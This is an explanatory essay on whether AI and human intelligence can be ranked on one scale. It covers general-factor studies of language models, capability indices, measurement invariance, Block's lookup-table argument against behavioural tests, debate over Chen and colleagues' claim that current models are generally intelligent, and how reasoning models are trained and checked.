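Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would threaten human survival, do not think intelligence is a scalar, meaning a quantity that a single number can express. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also accepts that more computing hardware will not always produce a smarter AI. They say that animal intelligence is not a scalar either, but that there is still a clear gap between chimpanzees and people, who have reached the moon. They think a similar gap could open between AI and us.

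The comparison between people and chimpanzees requires only that people have a large lead on the tasks that decide who gets their way, such as planning, making tools and organising others, not that they are better at everything. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible because minds can't be ranked on one scale. But the comparison alone is no reason to expect AI to gain a similar lead over people, which depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do. According to the Princeton post, machines are likely to overtake people gradually, in one dimension of intelligence after another, with a long period in which each is better at some things.

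### Why people's test scores go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If abilities were unrelated, a single number would describe a person's mind badly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between a wide range of such tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single "general intelligence", or g.

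Statisticians extract this general factor by putting all the tests on a common footing, so that each has the same average and the same spread. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people:

G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ

Each z is a person's adjusted score on one of the k tests, and each v is the weight of that test. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the weighted sum of these scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ.

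If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the general factor's share of the variance across *k* tests is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. With a correlation of 0.45, the share is 56% for five tests, about 50% for ten and 48% for twenty. Even with no correlation, it would be 25% for four tests, because the largest of four factors must account for at least a quarter of the variance. Percentages from batteries of different sizes are therefore not strictly comparable.

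The general factor of intelligence, g, is a robust finding. Psychologists have built batteries of quite different tests whose general factors correlate at more than 0.95, and g strongly predicts performance at school and at work. For the abilities that mental tests cover, the evidence contradicts Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in describing different human skills as poorly correlated. Their claim is more plausible for capacities that such tests usually leave out, like five-finger grasping. The general factor also leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so people with the same overall score can have quite different strengths.

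Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlations. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that every task draws on, and later psychologists have identified it with the brain's processing speed or a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any single common factor. If the mind has 100 small, independent elements and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 elements, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. That is very close to the observed average, though none of the 100 elements is general intelligence.

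According to mutualism, a more recent theory, abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows more of a mathematics lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out what a new word means. After some years the two abilities become correlated, even if they started out unrelated. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it. According to both Thomson's theory and mutualism, the pattern is real, with qualifications, but no single capacity causes it.

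The cause may not matter much for ranking people, because a summary can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to a real thing. But a general factor describes differences within one group. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, and the factor in dogs can be used to compare one dog with another, but not to compare dogs with people. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs, so one number for size predicts both fairly well in people, but it would predict a kangaroo's arms very badly.

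Ilić and Gignac point out a related confusion over the word "general". When computer scientists speak of artificial general intelligence, they usually mean a level of ability, normally the human level. In psychology, general intelligence is a pattern of correlations that appears among weak performers as well as strong ones. A group of language models could therefore show that pattern perfectly even if every one of them performed worse than any schoolchild.

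### The general factor in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they did not find that one factor was enough. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variance. The sample was small, and the factors fit the data poorly by the usual standards. Still, models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on plain text prediction, which suggests that these are separate abilities.

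Ilić and Gignac compared many more models on 12 tests, using the 591 that remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the average correlation in that study was 0.73 and that the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly acquired knowledge.

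The models in both studies are long out of date, but newer studies with other samples mostly also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports one general factor, though some tests remain correlated after that factor is accounted for. For example, models that did unusually well at guessing how an everyday scene continues tended to do a little worse on a test that penalises popular misconceptions.

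Language models appear to fit on a single scale better than people do, at least partly because models differ enormously in size and date. Large new models are better than small old ones at nearly everything, so models' scores on any two tests will correlate even if the tests measure largely unrelated abilities. Arithmetic and drawing scores would correlate for the same reason in a group of toddlers and adults.

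Kearns tested the effect of size on 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that the number of weights predicted, it fell to 0.48, and some pairs of tasks had slightly negative correlations. He argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. When he built size into his statistical model as a separate influence on several capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared. In his own data, however, size seems to explain only part of the correlation between tasks. The remaining average of 0.48 is about as high as the one among people, and size predicted between 12% and 52% of the differences in scores on individual tasks.

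Krakauer made a similar correction for time, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variance in scores. The share fell to 77% after he removed the steady improvement with release date. Models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

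Krakauer also looked for changes over time, using four benchmarks. The general factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the following months, and 64% among the most recent ones, which include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. He suggests that the ability to search thoroughly for an answer and the ability to recall a broad range of facts have started to become less correlated. This would be an important change, and one would expect it if companies now train models for particular strengths. But the 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer himself says that sample is too small to confirm the change.

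Another of his arguments for specialisation is less convincing. After subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction produces this result almost by itself, because all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor. What is left of a model's five scores therefore has to add up to roughly zero, so a surplus on one benchmark means a deficit on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

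Language models are also an unusual population for factor studies. As Krakauer points out, they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, each is designed to improve on the ones before it, and companies train them with the known benchmarks in mind. Shared data could produce correlations much as Thomson's shared elements do. So the factor studies justify a rough ranking of language models, but they do not show that one model has more of a single capacity than another.

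### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models take all the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that places models on one line all the same. It does so with a method like those of item response theory, the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is:

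score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer adjusts all of these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 0.5.

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 1 should score 0.73 on the easy one and 0.27 on the hard one. A second model that has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 0.5 must have a capability of 2, so it should score 0.88 on the easy one. The method can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test.

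The prediction depends only on C − D, the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is a convention, and it makes no sense to say that a model with an index of 150 is a fifth more capable than one with 125. The method also assumes from the start that capability has a single dimension, so every benchmark should rank the models in the same order. If a model is unusually bad at one thing, that appears only as a larger error in the fit.

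This fit includes only AI models, so a rising index shows that newer models do better than older ones but does not by itself show how either compares with people. Adding a person would require their scores on the same benchmarks, and the benchmarks would have to be in the same order of difficulty for people as for models. Suppose a person scores 0.27 on the benchmark that is easy for models and 0.73 on the one that is hard for them. The first score implies a capability of −1 and the second a capability of 3. The midpoint, 1, predicts scores of 0.73 and 0.27, the reverse of the actual scores, so it would be a poor description of that person.

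### What an IQ score means for a machine

An IQ score compares a person with a reference sample of people whose average is set at 100. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this shows human-level general intelligence, because the tests work by correlation. In people, skill at the puzzles in IQ tests may go along with a broader set of abilities, so it can be a useful sign of them. Nobody can assume that the same correlation holds in a machine.

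Psychologists call the condition that such a comparison has to meet measurement invariance. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains it as the requirement that a test measure the same thing in the same way across different groups. *Position* (2025) gives the formal version:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test result, ξ (xi) is the trait the test is meant to measure, y is a particular level of that trait, g is the group, and F gives the probabilities of the possible results. In words, once we know how much of the trait a test-taker has, learning their group should not change the score we expect.

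*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by both native English speakers and learners of English. A learner may get a wordy problem wrong despite being just as good at mathematics as a native speaker. Examiners can detect this by comparing how hard each question is for the two groups, and they can drop the questions where the difficulty differs.

Some items on intelligence tests probably measure something different in a language model than in a person. In a digit span test, a person hears a row of digits and repeats them immediately, which measures short-term memory. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so the task is closer to copying from a page. Among people who have heard and read similar amounts, knowing more words may be a sign of learning faster. But a model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime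 may know all the words on a vocabulary test without being a quick learner.

A test can respond equally well to a trait in two groups and still be unfair to one of them. Suppose people score 100 + 10 × their level of the trait on a puzzle test, while models score 120 + 10 × their level because their training has made them familiar with this type of puzzle. Each extra level adds ten points in both groups, which psychologists call metric invariance. But a person who scores 120 has a level of 2, while a model with the same score has a level of 0. Metric invariance alone therefore lets psychologists compare two people or two models, but not a person with a model.

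The clearest evidence so far that human tests change their meaning when given to language models comes from personality questionnaires. These often ask about a trait in both directions, such as whether one is talkative and whether one is quiet. A person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 language models and found that answers to the two kinds of item correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 in people. The models tended strongly to agree with whatever the item said. This sort of bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

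*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models took a standard personality test. Their answers looked consistent by the usual statistic but lacked the five-part structure found in people's answers. Consistent answers therefore don't guarantee that a test measures the same thing in a model as in people.

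Personality questionnaires have no right answers, and a habit of agreeing would not help a model much on a reasoning test. The results therefore do not prove that IQ tests fail in the same way, but they do show that researchers have to check. *GYROval* reports that some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding even for comparisons between human cultures. Others have shown that ignoring it distorts the conclusions.

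If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 and a person solves 70, the model did better on those puzzles, whatever the puzzles measure in either of them. Treating the 90 as evidence of how intelligent the model is requires measurement invariance, which means that the puzzles measure the same thing in the model as in people.

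## Whether good answers are enough

A model that works out the answers to 90 puzzles gets the same score as one that has memorised them. Whether they are equally intelligent depends on whether intelligence is only about what a system does or also about how it does it. The modern argument about this goes back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines based entirely on conversation.

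### Turing's test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is the person. Turing treated passing as sufficient for intelligence, but he knew the test might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine that thinks very differently from us might also fail to pass for a person. Turing replied that this objection need not trouble us if some machine does pass.

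Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people. This suggests that the test partly measures what judges expect a person to sound like. According to *Beyond the Turing test*, from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human likeness still influences debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

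The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) how easily a machine can fool people. His example is Joseph Weizenbaum's two-hundred-line program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. The program ranked "father" above "everybody", so it might answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

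Block therefore improves the test before he attacks it. He removes the judge by supposing that we can define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's impression. He also requires only the capacity to succeed, rather than actual success, so that a paralysed person still counts as intelligent. On the improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being smarter than someone else.

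This version avoids some familiar objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are a matter of how one behaves or would behave. People can pretend to be in pain, so pain must be more than behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

### Block's machine

Block's answer is a machine that does exactly that:

1. Take every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is finite, though enormous.
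2. A large and clever team picks out all the sequences that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team imagines a definite character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The team records these conversations on tape.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
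5. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that has a sensible reply to everything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He uses it to attack the premise that a capacity for sensible replies is sufficient for intelligence. If the machine has that capacity but no intelligence, the premise is false, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Block calls this conclusion psychologism.

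One could object that Block is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops treating Jones's games as evidence of genius, without changing what "genius" means. Similarly, if Block's machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team that built it thought of that pun.

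Block says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than merely displaying its programmers', as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. He adds in a footnote that the machine in his thought experiment would be no more intelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident. So its defect is that its processing is extremely simple, and its programmers' intelligence only explains why it seems smarter than it is.

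### A table that plays perfect chess

Something rather like Block's machine exists for chess. An endgame tablebase lists positions with only a few pieces left, along with the result of each under best play. To choose a move, a program looks up the position each possible move leads to and picks the best one. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, from the free chess website Lichess, explains that the tables allow perfect play as far as the outcome is concerned. A program that uses them never turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss.

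The tables also record the distance to the next capture, pawn move or checkmate, because a game can end in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Some of the program's moves look strange because it plays for the nearest of these events rather than the quickest checkmate. An observer might mistake them for ideas too deep for people to follow.

Few people would call the table intelligent, and its simplicity seems to be the reason. A program fills in such a table by working backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates, to the positions that lead to them. No person thought of each good move the way Block's team thought of each pun, so the table's play can't be credited to a human player. This supports Block's footnote about the cosmic accident.

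However, the tablebase is a weaker counterexample than Block's machine because it does only one thing, and it has no entries for positions with more than seven pieces. Anyone who defines intelligence by achievement across many tasks can exclude it without examining how it works. It would also score close to zero on Chollet's efficiency measure, since the finished table already contains the solution. The tablebase proves that perfect performance on one task can come from lookup, but only Block's imaginary machine extends the point to conversation about anything.

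### Whether the size of the table matters

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. Block considers this himself, using the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure that Block admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then:

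(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A tree needs less space, because it stores one reply to each possible remark and branches only when the interrogator speaks. After 50 remarks from the interrogator, it still has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, so even if each could hold one branch, the tree could cover only five of the interrogator's remarks.

Chess tables grow in a similar way. According to Surf Wiki, the tables for seven pieces take up 18.4 terabytes, down from about 140 in an earlier set. Ronald de Man, who worked on the smaller set, estimated that tables for eight pieces would need 2,000 terabytes, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. That is about 109 times as much for one extra piece, and at the same rate, tables for nine pieces would need more than 200,000 terabytes.

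Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible replies, one conceivable exception refutes the definition, however large the machine would have to be. The philosopher Tim Maudlin agrees in a comment on Daily Nous that size is beside the point. This seems right as a reply to a definition. But for someone trying to judge whether a real system is intelligent, it matters a great deal that the machine cannot physically exist.

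GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Block's possible opening remarks outnumber them by more than five thousand to one. It cannot store a separate reply even to each opening remark, so it has to use the same weights for many different conversations. Compactness alone proves little, though. Weizenbaum's program fitted into two hundred lines and could reply to anything, but its replies were not very good.

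Compression also differs from generalisation, which means giving correct answers to cases that nobody stored. A table of every product up to 999 × 999 has about a million entries. Compressing it saves space but adds no new products. The method taught in school needs only the hundred products of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. A system that keeps solving new problems correctly with limited memory must therefore work more like the school method than like the table.

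The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block considers adding this to the definition of intelligence, so that sensible replies count only if the system avoids the explosion. He points out that this is a condition on the processing, so accepting it concedes his main claim. He also says that people may not avoid the explosion either, but only postpone it long enough for practical purposes.

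He also expects that clever engineers could get quite far with a small set of stored conversations and some tricks, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. An hour of ordinary chat is therefore weaker evidence than one might think from the number 10¹⁵⁰⁰. New and difficult problems are better evidence, because a program can't produce a correct proof by making its failures look like lapses of attention.

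### The argument from behaviour

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that current language models have general intelligence. As Johnson describes it, their article in *Nature* defines general intelligence by breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within them). They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either. They also do not require human-like processing or superhuman ability.

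They then set out three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

- The Turing-test tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes gold medals at international olympiads, problems at doctoral level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the best models have reached the first two. They consider the third unnecessary because hardly any person reaches it, and it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a human. Their central comparison, quoted by Daily Nous, is with how we judge other people's intelligence. We infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving rather than by looking inside their heads, and the evidence accumulates without any single decisive test. They hold that the same applies to machines.

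The argument does not have to be behaviourist, because good answers can be evidence of intelligence even if Block is right that intelligence does not consist in giving them. Smoke, similarly, is good evidence of fire even though a machine can produce it without one. The article's starting definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", is more vulnerable to Block's argument.

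Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, which the article does not require. Chen and colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi would still be intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when asked. They add that an alien that talks to us by radio would be intelligent too, so intelligence does not require a body. Conner objects that such examples establish intelligence but not general intelligence. His point has some force, since an oracle could know everything about grain prices and nothing else, though an oracle that answered well on every subject would be harder to exclude.

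*Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because people often use "AGI" to mean the ability to do a person's whole job, which takes more than answering questions well.

### Whether a machine's origin changes the evidence

Maudlin mainly objects that we should not draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour when we know different things about what produced it. He says that inferring intelligence from behaviour is an inference to the best explanation, so it must use all the available information. In a grocery shop, for example, a quick look is enough to tell that something is a fruit. It would no longer be enough if we learned that many people were making convincing fakes and that some might be on sale there. He therefore rejects the charge of bias, because the fact that an answer came from a human brain, without help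 from a phone, is relevant evidence about how it was produced.

A little arithmetic shows how much the background can matter. Suppose a student is as likely as not to be able to solve problems of a certain kind. The odds change after a correct answer by the standard rule:

new odds = old odds × P(correct if able) / P(correct if unable)

Without a phone, an able student gets the problem right 90% of the time and an unable one 5% of the time. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the student is able by 0.9/0.05 = 18. If students can search for the solution on a phone, an unable one might get it right 85% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies those odds by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of ability.

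So Maudlin is right that people and models can deserve different conclusions after giving identical answers. But an answer regains its full weight as evidence if the problem is new and its solution is nowhere online, because the phone no longer helps and the factor returns to 18. For a model, the equivalent is a problem whose solution was not in the training data or within reach of its search tools. The fact that engineers built the model matters if it makes copying or another shortcut more likely. It is harder to see why it should matter once testers have excluded the shortcuts.

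Maudlin seems to want more than this. He thinks intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour, and that we attribute it to others when we have reason to think they do something "appropriately similar to what we do". When another commenter asked whether excellent output alone could ever persuade him, he said no. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. The lookup table cannot settle that disagreement because a language model is not a lookup table.

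Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as comparable black boxes. He says that our concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands. Engineers built the models, and we know that they work by being statistically optimised to predict the next piece of text. In his view, this is enough to explain what they do without invoking understanding or intelligence. He argues that establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

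"Predicting the next piece of text" describes the task, not the method. After "347 × 26 =", the right continuation is 9022. A system could produce it by remembering the product, by multiplying, or by combining a rough estimate with a rule for the last digit. All three methods predict text, but only some of them would work for new numbers. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of the models in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers know something about the methods inside models, but they cannot work them out from the training objective alone.

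Vannacci's standard would also be impossible to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people say by the activity of their neurons, the same reasoning would imply that we no longer need to suppose people are intelligent. It makes more sense to say that the neurons explain how people are intelligent, and a model's mechanism might likewise explain how the model is. Still, Vannacci is right that models, unlike people, are trained to reproduce human writing, so we should expect them to sound thoughtful whether or not they reason well. That weakens the first tier of Chen's evidence much more than the second.

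### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think this comparison is misplaced. They see a large model primarily as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, like writing, print or a library, rather than as an intelligent agent. They also compare models to markets. A price sums up many facts about production and demand in one number, which buyers can use without knowing those facts. A model similarly condenses an enormous body of text, losing some detail, and lets people rearrange the result in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

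They say that people and other animals, by contrast, perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this one day but think current ones are very far from it. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper that builds on this work, calls it a category mistake to see large models as early versions of agents with their own motives.

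The account explains a good deal about where a model's abilities come from. It also fits Block's idea of borrowed intelligence, with millions of writers in place of his programmers. But those programmers had thought of every reply, whereas a model can produce combinations nobody wrote, as in the Erdős proof Hinton cited. Earlier mathematicians deserve credit for the methods in that proof, just as they do when a person proves a theorem with methods learned from books.

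A cultural technology can still be compared with people. One can ask whether a market allocates grain better than a committee, even though a market is not a person. Farrell and colleagues want to draw attention to models' effects on society, and their description may well be more useful for that than a ranking. But it does not show that comparing problem-solving ability is a mistake.

Their claim about agency has partly held up. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) assesses nine kinds of system, including programs that use a language model to write and test code. The researchers judge that these coding agents do try things and revise their plans when a test fails. But the agents do not revise their understanding of the task, and in all nine kinds of system a person sets the objective. These are the researchers' own classifications, not experimental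 results. If the classifications are right, current agents have some of the capacities on Farrell's list but do not design their own goals.

### What a process requirement has to specify

Even if Block is right that the process matters, it does not follow that a machine has to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work differently from ours. For example, a human might draw conclusions directly from English sentences, while a Martian first translates them into a logical language that makes the conclusions easier to draw. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His requirement excludes only certain kinds of processing, and he admits he cannot say much about the "richness" his machine lacks.

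Richardson and colleagues distinguish three grades of likeness. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs. They have hard equivalence if they also use the same basic operations and the same step-by-step procedure, which the researchers consider neither attainable nor desirable for AI. Strong equivalence falls between the two and requires systems to share seven features of problem-solving, though each may realise them differently. The features include trying and revising, staying with uncertainty, responding to the material, deciding which problems are worth solving, and being changed by the work.

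The authors find the same cycle of trial and revision in bee swarms and slime moulds, so their standard does not simply describe people. But some of the features seem to belong more to a good working life than to intelligence. Their scoring could rank a solver with a worse answer above one with a better answer because the first went through a fuller process. A mathematician who sees a proof at once might score below a colleague who needed twenty attempts, which seems a strange result for a measure of intelligence.

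A more modest requirement would be that a limited set of parts and steps produces good answers to many kinds of problem, including problems whose answers nobody supplied. Block's machine fails because it needs a separate place on the tape for each reply. The tablebase fails because it has no answers for positions with more than seven pieces. A calculator generalises, but only within arithmetic, and Weizenbaum's program responds to any input, but rarely usefully. The Martians pass, and so do people, except when people recite something they have learned by heart.

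A requirement like this also needs a test that works for both people and machines. Richardson and colleagues describe a good example involving Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading, it often still matched people's choices, which suggests that it was not using what the instructions meant. The researchers got this evidence about Centaur's process by changing the problem and observing the answers, without examining the model's internals.

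Richardson and colleagues propose similar tests in which a solver gets a question with too little information, receives new facts halfway through, or returns to a problem weeks later without its notes. People could take all of these tests too. Parts of some already exist as benchmarks, but according to the paper, nobody has used those benchmarks to assess both people and machines.

Block also imagines a robot whose computer brain contains a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks the robot a question, the computer works out what you would say, and the robot says it. The robot needs no gigantic table and can cope with any new problem you could, so it would count as intelligent under the modest requirement. But Block thinks it arguably has no thoughts at all, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. His reason, given in another footnote, is that its internal states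 do not affect one another in the way our mental states do. That comes close to requiring that a machine think as we do, which is hard to reconcile with what he says about the Martians.

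## What makes machine reasoning smart

A method can give right answers to several problems and still be bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes correctly gets 1/4, and the same trick correctly turns 26/65 into 2/5. But it turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Reasoning models raise a similar worry because the steps they write before answering may look careful even when they aren't, and training often rewards only the final answer.

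### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model puts its input through the same number of layers for each word or part of a word it produces, so it has a fixed amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer 347 × 26 immediately, it must find the first digit of the product in a single pass through those layers. If it first writes that 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, those results become part of its input, and it only has to add them. Writing out steps therefore gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results.

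During training, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer the engineers know. Suppose it writes eight, and two are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the right attempts a score of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the words in the right attempts more probable and the words in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of this method with its model R1 in 2025. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would earn the full reward.

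The finished model still picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a hundred different attempts. One way to choose among them is to take the most common final answer, which works well if the wrong attempts reach different answers. Another is to have a grader, usually a second model or a human expert, score each attempt.

Mathematicians can also use a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most relevant one here is Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already checked. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n), and Lean will check each step. This check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original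 problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### The arithmetic of search

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a method has a 2% chance of being right on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 100 tries is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Using that answer requires some way to recognise it, because an attempt picked at random will still be right only 2% of the time.

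A mediocre grader removes much of the gain from making many attempts. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, about 2 are right and the grader wrongly accepts about 5 others, so only 29% of the accepted answers are right. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, which is a large part of why mathematics suits this method.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model has a 4% chance per try on half of the problems and no chance on the other half, its average is still 2%. But a hundred tries per problem would solve only 49% of all the problems, because repetition doesn't help with the second half.

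A proof checker is also not much use if the guesses are random. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ ways to write a thousand characters using 50 symbols, and hardly any of them prove anything. A system that finds a difficult proof within a million tries must be making very good guesses, even if nearly all of them fail.

### Cleverness and intelligence

In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubted current tools could reach genuine artificial general intelligence, but that a weaker "artificial general cleverness" was becoming real. He meant the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems with partly improvised methods, which might be random, brute-force, fallible, impossible to interpret, or traceable to similar tricks in the training data. Strict checking can filter the results and make such a system very useful. Tao compared the disappointment one may still feel to that of learning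 how a magician did a trick. He thinks cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people but much more separate in AI tools.

One objection is that people also guess and check. Mathematicians try small cases, follow analogies that fail and throw away most of what they write, and little of this work appears in the published proof. Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down thousands of formulas with hardly any proofs, could not always explain where they came from, and was sometimes wrong, but few people would call him merely clever.

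This objection shows that guessing does not rule out intelligence, but it leaves open whether some guessing is more intelligent than other guessing. Ramanujan's formulas were right so often that most of the credit belongs to his guesses rather than to later checking. For a machine, we also need to ask how much of its success comes from its guesses and how much from the filter that removes the wrong ones.

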